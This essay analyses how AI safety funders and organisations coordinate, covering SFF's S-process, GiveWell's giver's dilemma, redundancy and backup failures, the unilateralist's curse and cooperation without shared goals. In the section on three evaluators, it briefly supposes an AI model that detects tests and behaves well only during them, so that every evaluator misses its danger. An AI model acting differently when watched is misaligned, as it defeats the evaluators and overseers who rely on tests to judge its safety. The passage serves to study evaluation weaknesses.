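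Duplication becomes more likely, and neglect less likely, as the shared project becomes more valuable relative to the funders' private projects. If the private projects were worth only 1 per unit, the same calculation would give *q* = 2/3. The funders would then neglect the shared project 1/9 of the time and both fund it 4/9 of the time.

The problem would remain even if the funders shared all their goals. Suppose each funder also valued the other's private project at 2 per unit. The best outcome would then be worth 500 to both, and neither would care who paid for what. But without communication, *q* would still be 1/3, because what B spends on its own project adds the same amount to A's total whatever A does. One honest conversation would solve the problem if goals were fully shared, but it helps less when they are only partly shared, because each funder then gains by understating how much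 it values the shared project.

An agreement to split is fairly stable once both funders expect it. If B puts in 50, A's best reply is also 50, since each unit is worth 3 in the shared project until that project is full and only 2 elsewhere. But the same is true of 30 and 70, or any other pair that adds up to 100, so the funders still have to settle on one. If the shared project were worth only 1.5 per unit to each, splitting would still leave both better off than neglecting it (250 against 200), but each would gain by breaking the agreement. They would then need to cooperate, each accepting a loss for the other's benefit, as well as coordinate.

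### The giver's dilemma

The charity evaluator GiveWell has faced this problem in practice. Its *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other is going to give, they can spend their own money elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell preferred that they be honest and pay half each. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes how waiting can leave the charity both donors like best with nothing, because each gives to a second favourite.

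GiveWell was advising Good Ventures, the foundation that now provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, and expected it to give rather more than all the individual donors combined. GiveWell had Good Ventures announce its grants before the main giving season. It rejected the alternative, in which Good Ventures would wait until the end of the year and top up each charity to exactly the right amount, because an individual's gift to one charity would then only have moved Good Ventures' money to another. GiveWell also decided to update donors only when a charity was sure to receive as much as it could use well, rather than publish frequent updates on donations.

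In another case, a donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million in total, while the donor's limit was $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully adjusted for the planned gift, it would have recommended $1 million less from other people, so SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million and the donor's gift would have added nothing. If the donor had not told GiveWell until the end of the season, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed.

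Rules other than an equal split could also be fair. One reader suggested weighting the two possible totals, $6.3 million and $7.3 million, by the money behind each, which would have given about $6.53 million. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected to splitting between Good Ventures and ordinary donors, partly because Good Ventures was so much larger, and saw no need to treat other donors as opponents who might take advantage. Another reader pointed out that Alice and Bob need to split only if each trusts their own judgement more than the other's. Otherwise, one could fill the gap while the other paid for the next best thing.

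### How the S-process combines different judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has built software for its "S-process" (short for simulation process). The process lets people with different opinions allocate money together without first agreeing on what is best.

1. Organisations apply. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a "speculation grant", a quick award from one of a group of trusted people.
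2. The funder chooses several recommenders to study the applications.
3. For each application, every recommender estimates the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.
4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their figures.
5. The funder makes similar estimates for the recommenders, setting out how valuable it would be to let each of them direct more money.
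6. The software hands out imaginary money in small amounts, such as $1,000. Each amount goes to the recommender the funder currently values most, and then to that recommender's best remaining use. The software updates all the values and repeats the step.
7. The funder looks at the result and decides how much to give.

For example, suppose that two recommenders share a favourite project. Both value its first $1,000 at 10 points, and the value of each further $1,000 falls steadily, reaching zero at $100,000. Each also has a private favourite whose first $1,000 is worth 6 points. Both fund only the shared favourite until it has $40,000. The next $1,000 for it is then also worth 6 points, so they begin to fund their private favourites as well. Neither has to guess what the other will fund, because the software takes account of every payment already made.

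At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded even if the others would give it nothing. The fund's 2025 round had six recommenders in its main track, three in a "freedom" track and three in a "fairness" track. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, with $1,561,000 from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track and nothing from the fairness track. A committee that required broad agreement might well have refused to fund the institute.

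Recommendations in the round totalled $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million that the fund had forecast. About $9.7 million of this was pledged to match donations from other people. The fund introduced these matching pledges to encourage more donors and make its grantees less dependent on it. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated a total of $20–40 million, including new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

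The S-process has several weaknesses. The giver's dilemma can return among the recommenders, since one of them could give a popular project a low score and leave the others to fund it. Habryka, who helped to build the system, says in the conversation with Chen that this is why the funder should move last, after checking whether anyone is gaming the scores. Applicants can also gain by asking for more. A recommender in an earlier round noted that, by default, the software assumed that the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the group could use. After the first $50,000, the next dollar would be worth 50% less than the first for a group that could use $100,000, but only 5% less for a group that could use $1 million.

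Habryka also has practical complaints: the main round runs once a year, the application is long and confusing, and recommenders are supposed to read everything, even outside their expertise. He says that in 2026 the fund's managers blocked speculation grants to advocacy organisations, delaying between $3 million and $10 million for about 25 groups that had expected the money. Habryka was planning a rival system with quarterly rounds, so he had a reason to stress the faults. But the episode shows that a process designed to take account of many opinions still depends on the people who run it.

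The S-process has also had little recent chance to coordinate different funders. A round in early 2021 had two, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement*, 2021). In 2025 and 2026 Tallinn was the only one, so the software combined the judgements of recommenders who were all spending his money. However, other donors can use the fund's published list of what its recommenders would support with more money, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Like any system for choosing among applications, the S-process can't fill a gap if nobody applies to fill it.

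### One dominant funder

Most AI safety money still comes from Coefficient Giving. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants in 2026. That is at least 25 times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimate for the same year, which also covers other causes. Lewars writes that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. A list of funders can make the field look more diverse than it is, because some of them pass money to one another. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, makes some of its grants through Manifund, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

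A single large funder is less likely to pay twice for the same thing by accident. But one programme officer's decision may then determine whether a grantee survives, and often nobody else could replace the money. A project that the officer overlooks or misjudges may find no other backer. Lewars would therefore rather have a second funder of Coefficient Giving's size than have Coefficient Giving double in size. Lewars, who advises wealthy donors and manages a fund, acknowledges the conflict of interest.

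Having more funders would also cause problems. Lewars reports that two grant-makers sometimes make large grants to the same organisation by accident, and that avoiding this takes effort from both. A harmful project also needs only one funder to go ahead, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If five funders judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund it. Lewars replies that a handful of professional funders who share information would run much less risk than a hundred who don't, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

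Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could create such funders. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. They have not promised this money to AI safety, and nonprofits in global health and animal welfare hope for some of it too. Lewars suggests that each founder could set up a separate foundation. That would spread the decisions among more people, but seven people who built a company together may well share some of its blind spots. Organisations that scrutinise Anthropic might also depend on its founders' money. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so Coefficient Giving will probably remain the dominant funder for some time.

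## When does duplicated work help, and when is it waste?

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in a 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap", that public agencies need duplication to protect them when one part fails. Public administrators have traditionally regarded such duplication as waste. Landau opens the article with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger. The airliner had a rudder problem, and the pilot explained afterwards that other features of the aircraft had made up for it.

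The argument draws on the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that a machine could be more reliable than any of its parts, for example by giving several identical units the same data and accepting the majority's answer. Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), infers that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring "geometric increases in reliability". Each extra unit costs about as much as the last but divides the remaining risk of total failure by some factor. Acquisition Talk, a blog about American military purchasing, adds that a second project can reveal errors in the first. For example, the US Department of Defense was paying more than $400 million per rocket launch on average, and learned how excessive this was only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

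Removing overlap can make an organisation fragile. *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) describes how the carmaker Chrysler tried to save money by no longer keeping a stock of parts. A strike soon afterwards idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because those plants had run out of parts. Landau and Chisholm advised managers to search for the faults that could bring down a whole programme and put backups there, rather than duplicate everything.

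### Bendor's test on public transport

Jonathan Bendor tested these ideas on transport agencies in three American urban areas in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980). In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate bus and rail agencies ran overlapping services. The buses suffered two long strikes, and the railway had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, one could keep running when the other stopped, and together they were more reliable than either alone. When the 1989 earthquake closed the Bay Bridge, commuters could use other bridges or the railway's tunnel under the bay, which had plenty of spare capacity, according to Access Magazine's *Redundancy the lesson from the Loma Prieta earthquake*.

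In Washington, D.C., one agency ran both buses and trains, and it did better than Bendor had expected, largely because its engineers chose a cautious design. However, its managers neglected the buses for several years while they finished the railway. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

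In Minneapolis–St. Paul, two agencies proposed rival transport systems. The contest gave state legislators a real choice and produced a final design that neither side had imagined at the start, but it also became personal. Bendor concluded that people had far more confidence in public monopolies than the evidence justified. Bendor's three cases can't show how often overlap helps, and Washington's experience suggests that a well-designed single system can sometimes work without it.

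### Three evaluators and one dangerous model

Suppose three evaluators test an AI model for a dangerous ability, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Real evaluators are unlikely to be so independent. They may use the same published tests or hire from the same training programmes. A model that detects tests and behaves well during them could also fool all three. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once.

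Suppose each evaluator misses the danger 20% of the time, and 30% of those misses come from a cause that makes all three miss it. That cause is present in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases. In the other 94%, each evaluator independently misses the danger with probability 0.14/0.94, or about 0.149, so all three miss it with probability 0.149³, or about 0.0033. The overall chance that all three miss it is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.0033, or about 6.3%, nearly eight times the 0.8% for fully independent evaluators.

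Adding a fourth evaluator of the same kind would barely reduce the chance that every evaluator misses the same problem, and no number of them could bring that chance below 6%. But if the original three differed enough that only 10% of their misses had a common cause, it would fall to 2.6%. A funder who already supports three evaluators should therefore usually pay for a different method before a fourth team.

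Engineers have found it hard to build backups that fail independently. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of the European rocket Ariane 5, whose guidance computer shut down in 1996 because it had produced a number too large to handle. It passed control to an identical backup, which failed in the same way milliseconds later, and the rocket broke apart. Links between failures can be harder to see when they come from the people who maintain the equipment. All the engines of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner once failed on the same flight because the same staff had serviced them and left the same seals out of each.

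Manufacturers try to prevent backups from failing in the same way by having separate teams design each one. Downer points out that teams from similar professional cultures tend to produce similar designs when given the same problem description. In experiments, varied designs were safer than identical copies, but less safe than truly independent ones would have been. Evaluators who came through the same few fellowships would probably also produce similar work, even if their organisations had no formal connection.

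Duplication also leaves fewer people for other dangers. Suppose biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are equally serious risks. With one evaluator on each, the average miss rate is 20%. If all three evaluators work on one risk, the miss rate there falls to 0.8%, but nobody checks the other two, so the average rises to (0.8 + 100 + 100)/3, or about 67%.

The first evaluator in an area cuts the miss rate by 80 percentage points, from 100% to 20%. An independent second evaluator cuts it by only 16 more, to 4%. Adding a second evaluator to one area while leaving another with none therefore makes sense only if the first area is more than five times as dangerous as the other. If 30% of misses have a common cause, the first area has to be nearly seven times as dangerous.

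### How backups can make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan of Stanford University warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's explanation of three ways this could happen.

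An extra component may introduce a fault that destroys the whole system. Another jet engine can keep an aircraft flying if the rest fail, but it can also explode. Boeing calculated that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more. Similarly, any additional guard might be working for the attackers. Every additional evaluator with access to an unreleased AI model is one more place somebody could steal it from.

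People may also take less care when they know that others are checking. Sagan calls this social shirking, and it does not affect machine parts, which are unaware of one another. Suppose each of the three evaluators now misses the danger 60% of the time, because each trusts the other two to find it. All three then miss it 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, slightly more than the 20% for one careful evaluator. The shirking has to be severe to have this effect. If the evaluators' misses are independent, three do worse than one careful evaluator only when each misses the danger more than about 58% of the time. If 30% of their misses had a common cause, the threshold would be about 49%.

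Finally, safeguards may encourage people to take greater risks. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might prevent a rubber ring from sealing a joint in one of its rockets. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer had supported a delay, but changed their minds when an official reminded them that the joint had a second ring, which the cold had also stiffened. Sagan's explanation is disputed, as other accounts blame pressure to launch on time or NASA's gradual acceptance of risk. Similarly, an AI developer might release a model sooner because three outside groups had tested it.

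Sagan's warning depends heavily on how much people shirk. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, asked what would happen if each addition instead lowered it by 15%, or 5%, of its current level. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force under each assumption.

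| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does harm, while under Bunn's mildest assumption even a sixth helps slightly. Bunn adds that having more guards can also make each one perform better. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them. No public data showed which assumption was closest to the truth, so Bunn proposed collecting some during the mock attacks that plants already had to undergo. Funders could run a similar test for AI by planting a known danger in a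 model, then comparing evaluators who think they are the only ones checking with evaluators who know others are checking too.

Common causes probably matter more than shirking. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated officials who keep hiring guards until a site seems secure. When some of the new guards were infiltrators, security rose, then fell before reaching its target. Shirking wasted money and made infiltration more damaging, while greater risk-taking did not cause a backfire by itself. The result partly depends on the assumption that the site's ability to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. An organisation that also expanded supervision might avoid the decline.

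### Weakest effort, best effort and total effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) why extra effort is sometimes essential and sometimes useless. On an imaginary island, each resident maintains one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the weakest effort determines whether everyone stays dry. If several batteries fire at a single incoming missile, one hit is enough, so only the best effort counts. Many other shared benefits depend on the sum of everyone's contributions. AI safety includes tasks of all three kinds.

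| What decides the result | AI safety task | What one more similar effort adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest effort | Keeping dangerous models from thieves when several developers each have one | Nothing, unless it improves the least secure developer |
| Best effort | Finding a reliable test for deception that anyone can then use | Another chance of success, until somebody succeeds |
| Sum of efforts | Collecting reports of AI accidents | About as much as the last one, if the reports are new |

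Hirshleifer showed that free riding is least serious when the weakest effort determines the outcome, because nobody else can make up for what one participant fails to do. This also gives stronger participants a reason to help or police weaker ones, as American nuclear operators did when they began inspecting one another's plants. Free riding is worst when only the best effort counts, since everyone would like somebody else to make that effort.

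Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, similarly distinguish tasks where a government can use everything its agencies produce from those where it needs only the best result. They also ask whether the agencies differ. American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles could each have devastated the Soviet Union on their own, but they worked in very different ways, which made it less likely that one Soviet breakthrough would disable all three. In the 1950s the Air Force and the Army built two medium-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, that a general called "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore consider this duplication wasteful and attribute it to each service's wish to expand.

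Many of the seventy-four AI risk taxonomies are probably closer to wasteful duplication, like the Thor and Jupiter missile programmes. A reader who wants a general list of dangers needs one good list, and a second that divides the same dangers slightly differently adds little.

### Why researchers should not all back the favourite

Researchers often can't tell which method will work, which strengthens the case for several groups with the same aim. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better if some members pursue a method that everyone in it thinks is less promising. Suppose ten researchers can choose between method A, which has a 60% chance of success, and method B, which has a 30% chance. Each method needs five people and gains nothing from more. If everyone picks method A, the community has a 60% chance of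 success. If five work on each, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%.

Kitcher noticed that ambition can help produce this split, because researchers who want credit may have a better chance of getting it where they have fewer competitors. But the prestige of a popular question also attracts them, so ambition won't necessarily spread researchers out in the right proportions.

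In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's computer models, researchers repeatedly test whichever of two methods they think is better and tell their contacts what they found. When everyone hears every result, a few unlucky trials can lead the whole community to abandon the better method. Nobody then tests it again, so nobody discovers the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree, but more often settle on the better method.

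Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) uses research on the cause of stomach ulcers as its historical example. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation. Decades passed before others showed that bacteria were responsible. Zollman does not recommend permanent isolation, since researchers who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree.

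Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that limited communication helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases, mainly when the community is small and the two methods being compared are hard to tell apart. Parts of AI safety may fit that description, and there two groups working on the same problem might benefit from sharing their data but waiting to agree on what it means.

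### When one group's mistake is enough

The unilateralist's curse can arise among independent groups of any kind, not just funders, when any one of them can act on behalf of everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a team of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

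In AI, five groups might each discover a technique that would help people build dangerous models. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does is 41%, as it was for the five funders. This can happen even if no group is reckless, because the most optimistic group effectively decides for all five, and its estimate is likely to be too optimistic even when every group estimates honestly.

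Independence therefore increases the risk here, whereas it helps with evaluators. If the five groups always made the same mistakes, the risk of publication would be only 10%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups in this position discuss their evidence before acting, or that each do what it thinks a majority would choose. If publication required three of the five to approve, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong decision would fall below 1%.

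Requiring unanimity would be safer still, but it would block many good decisions. If each group had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a useful publication, at least one would object 41% of the time. The same problem arises when a single evaluator's alarm can stop a model's release. If three independent evaluators each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one does so about 14% of the time.

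Conformity could also suppress the unpopular research that Kitcher and Zollman want to protect. The two recommendations are easier to reconcile if they apply to different decisions. A group that tries an unlikely method usually wastes only its own money and can stop, whereas a group that publishes a dangerous technique can't take it back once others have read about it.

### Friendly competition or one central plan?

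Some members of the effective altruism community have argued for more than one organisation in each area. If only one group does an important job, people may hesitate to criticise the group for fear of harming its work, and the group is under less pressure to do the job well. A second group makes criticism safer, can take over if the first fails, and can help people whom the first turns away. There are exceptions, such as a discussion platform, which is more useful if everyone is on it.

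One commentator observed that charitable organisations often avoid work that another group seems to have claimed. Roles then go to whoever arrived first, and outsiders may assume that the group covers more than it does. For example, a policy centre that studies AI and national security may have no interest in regulating medical AI, but its existence can discourage someone else from working on that. The commentator also suggested that a field may need a second organisation working on its biggest problem before it needs any working on its twelfth biggest. The evaluator example supports this if the biggest problem is more than five to seven times as dangerous as the twelfth, which seems quite possible.

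The opposite proposal is a single plan for the whole field. A newcomer to AI safety from the private sector asked about thirty people what the overall plan was and found no consensus. The newcomer proposed a short public plan that groups would keep revising, with critics ideally offering better alternatives. It would show where groups were duplicating work and which projects, however well done, had no place in any route to safety.

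The best argument for this plan is that a solution to one problem can still leave gaps. If Redwood Research found a way to control even a superintelligent AI, somebody would still have to make every developer use it. Somebody would also have to enforce any international agreement to slow development. The first draft of the plan therefore listed four problems (misalignment, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and added the task of enforcing the solutions worldwide. In Hirshleifer's terms, the researchers' best effort may be excellent, but the result still depends on the weakest developer.

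The newcomer acknowledged that a mistaken central plan could mislead everybody at once and crowd out an unlikely idea that would have worked. The proposed answer was to reserve some of the plan's resources for alternatives. This would help, but whoever ran the plan would also choose the alternatives, which could then rest on the same assumptions. Agreement on a plan might also be hard to reach. One reader checked a website for rating AI safety plans and found only one plan with a score above zero.

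Groups could get much of the benefit of coordination without agreeing on a plan. A public list of who is working on what, and which steps nobody has taken on, would help them avoid accidental duplication while leaving them free to disagree about methods. Developers would still need common rules for securing dangerous models, because one careless company can undo the work of all the others.

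## Must organisations share goals to cooperate usefully?

Organisations can use a public list of one another's projects without agreeing on goals. Joint work is harder, because somebody has to decide its purpose. A cautious organisation might therefore reasonably work only with partners that share its goals.

### The case for sharing goals first

If a group that fears human extinction and a group that fights biased hiring software write a joint statement, each will strike out whatever it can't accept, and little may remain. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) favour cooperation between such groups but warn against agreements such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which is too vague to act on.

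Joint work can also dilute each group's priorities. Staff spend time on the goals the partners share, which may not be any partner's top priority. If allies would find an argument strange, staff may stop making it even though they believe it, which weakens both their thinking and their message.

Partners also lend each other credibility. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, the 2026 comparison of ethics and safety papers, warns that one field can invoke the other's concerns to deflect criticism without changing its own methods or priorities. A group that thinks its partner's work is harmful would then be helping to protect that work.

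Finally, an alliance may collapse when the partners have to choose between their goals. If a regulator can afford only one testing programme, they will disagree about whether it should check AI systems for discrimination or for whether they help people make biological weapons. By then, each partner may have dropped plans of its own because it was relying on the other.

These are real dangers, but they come from particular kinds of agreement. Sociologists, lawyers and philosophers have described other kinds that require the parties to share much less than a goal.

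### How a zoology museum combined different aims

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) is a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander, a sugar heiress and amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 to record California's wildlife before development destroyed it. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted evidence for a theory that changes in the environment drive natural selection. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and wanted scientific backing for conservation, while trappers wanted money. The university wanted prestige and was happy to have a museum as long as Alexander paid for it.

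Grinnell made their work fit together with strict rules for preserving and labelling animals. Collectors had to note where, when and in what habitat they caught each one. The rules covered how to collect, not why, so a collector could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory.

The groups also relied on what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects. These are things that several groups use for different purposes but still recognise as the same thing. Star and Griesemer found four types:

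- **Repositories** are ordered collections, such as the museum's specimens. Each group takes what it needs without having to negotiate over purposes.
- **Ideal types** are descriptions vague enough for everyone to adapt, such as the concept of a species.
- **Coincident boundaries** give different contents the same outline. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same borders but showed ecological zones.
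- **Standardised forms** make reports from scattered people comparable. Collectors filled one in for each animal.

A database of AI incidents could work the same way. One researcher could search it for unfair loan decisions and another for AI agents that ignored instructions, and neither would need to think the other's question was important. They would only need to want good records and be willing to follow the same rules for making them.

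Such an arrangement works less well when contributors don't care about the quality others need. Alexander complained that trappers kept breaking skulls by hitting animals on the head, and that they were annoyed by the extra care the museum wanted in skinning. A company that reports an AI incident only because the law requires it may likewise leave out the details researchers need most.

Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation does not require consensus. Their account suggests a slightly weaker conclusion, since many of the participants wanted to preserve California's nature and the others took part for money. The museum also had a patron who paid the salaries and approved the expeditions, and so could settle disputes. The case is a good example of cooperation with partly shared goals, but it doesn't show that people with no goals in common could have done the same.

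### Agreeing on what to do but not why

People can support a law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might yield a medicine. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the parties agree on what to do, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, but not on the deeper theory behind it.

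Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence of how small changes in a sentence affected the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences judges had imposed in the past, giving specific reasons wherever it departed from them.

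Sunstein thinks such agreements suit busy people who have to go on living together. Those who lose a dispute lose only that decision. Nobody has ruled out their principles, and they may win next time. The parties can also still change their minds as they learn more.

However, agreement doesn't make an outcome good. As Sunstein concedes, the commission may have built past ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. AI organisations would run the same risk if they adopted current industry practice as a common standard just because they couldn't agree on a better one.

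People can also agree on a principle while disagreeing about what it means in practice. Legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving others to work out the details. Vague joint statements about AI are agreements of this sort. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) instead emphasises agreement on particular outcomes. Partners could check which sort of agreement they have by asking whether it settles any actual case, such as whether a given company must report a given accident.

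In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy could be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. He wanted them to agree on more than convenient wording. In an overlapping consensus, they all support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A religious believer might defend freedom of conscience because faith has to be voluntary, and a secular liberal because people should direct their own lives.

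Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is useful. They differ in whether each side would still support the arrangement if it became dominant. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy, so any toleration between them was a truce that would have ended once either side was strong enough to suppress the other.

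An overlapping consensus requires more agreement than the museum did, because the parties must share a moral principle. Rawls accepts that this is often impossible until people's beliefs change. Few AI risk organisations will ever dominate the field, but they can still ask Rawls's question of whether a partner would keep cooperating if the balance of power shifted. For example, would a funder that cares mainly about extinction keep paying for reports of discrimination if every other backer of an incident database left? If not, its partners should prepare for it to lose interest. Some political theorists have since used formal models to argue that self-interested agreements can also survive shifts in power, so these may still be worth having.

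### Trading on disagreement

Differences in moral views can themselves make a deal possible, and the philosopher Toby Ord calls such deals moral trade. In an example from *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they value much more.

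Even opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, a charity they both like.

The deal can still be worthwhile if the two donors disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees the two campaign gifts as equivalent to a net $500 for their own campaign. The deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which is four times as much, so they should still trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

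Moral traders don't need a common goal or principle. Each only has to want something the other can provide, and to trust the other to provide it. Ord distinguishes two problems of trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has given up meat, which she can partly check. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have given it up anyway, and even Paul may be unsure of that.

AI risk organisations would face both problems. Suppose a safety funder pays for an audit of biased software, and in return an ethics group adds questions about dangerous abilities to its survey of AI companies. The funder can read the survey, but can't easily tell whether the ethics group would have added the questions anyway. Ord thinks this problem is smallest when the deal is short and the parties know each other's character.

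Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. A meat-eater might eat more meat, hoping to be paid to stop, and a campaign group might threaten to oppose a bill so that the bill's supporters will offer the group something to stay silent. Deals that please both parties can harm other people too. Ord expects the benefits to outweigh these problems, but there have been few organised markets to learn from. Websites helped American voters in different states to swap votes in 2000 and 2004. A 2012 site for cancelling out donations to opposing parties closed before anyone could use it.

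### When should A and B work together?

An example shows when organisations with different goals gain by working together. Organisation A gives extinction risk a weight of 0.9 and present harms a weight of 0.1. Organisation B reverses these weights. We can describe any project's result with two numbers, one for progress on extinction risk and one for progress on present harms.

If they work separately, A's project achieves (6, 0) and B's achieves (0, 6), for a total of (6, 6). The total is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6 to A, and 6 to B. They could instead put both budgets into a joint scheme for reporting AI incidents. The table shows what different results would be worth to each.

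| What they do | Combined result | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work separately | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| Run a productive joint scheme | (8, 8) | 8 | 8 |
| Run a weak joint scheme | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Run a joint scheme that favours A's aim | (10, 4) | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Work separately, when B's project also sets back A's aim | (4, 6) | 4.2 | 5.8 |

A and B should join the productive scheme and avoid the weak one, because cooperation is worthwhile only if each gains more from it than from working alone. Their disagreement doesn't change either decision. If both gave the two aims equal weight, the productive scheme would still be worth 8 to each, separate work 6 and the weak scheme 5.

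Agreement does affect which schemes benefit both organisations. If both weighed the two aims equally, the scheme that favours A's aim would be worth 7 to each, and both would join. With their actual weights, A would gain 3.4 and B would lose 1.4, so A would have to offer B something in return for joining.

In the last row, B's project achieves (−2, 6), because it helps with present harms but sets back work on extinction risk. Separate work is then worth only 4.2 to A and 5.8 to B. A would now gain 0.8 from the weak scheme, but B would lose 0.8.

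Compensating B may be difficult. A could offer to shift the scheme towards present harms, but if each unit gained there means one unit less progress on extinction risk, B is worse off until the scheme reaches (4, 6), where A gains nothing either. A needs to offer something that B values and that A loses little by giving. Suppose A has a spare analyst who could achieve either 0.5 on extinction risk or 1 on present harms. If A joins the weak scheme with B and assigns the analyst to present harms, the total is (5, 6), worth 5.1 to A and 5.9 to B. If they work separately and the analyst stays on extinction risk, the total is (4.5, 6), worth 4.65 to A and 5.85 to B. Both prefer the deal, though B gains only 0.05 from it.

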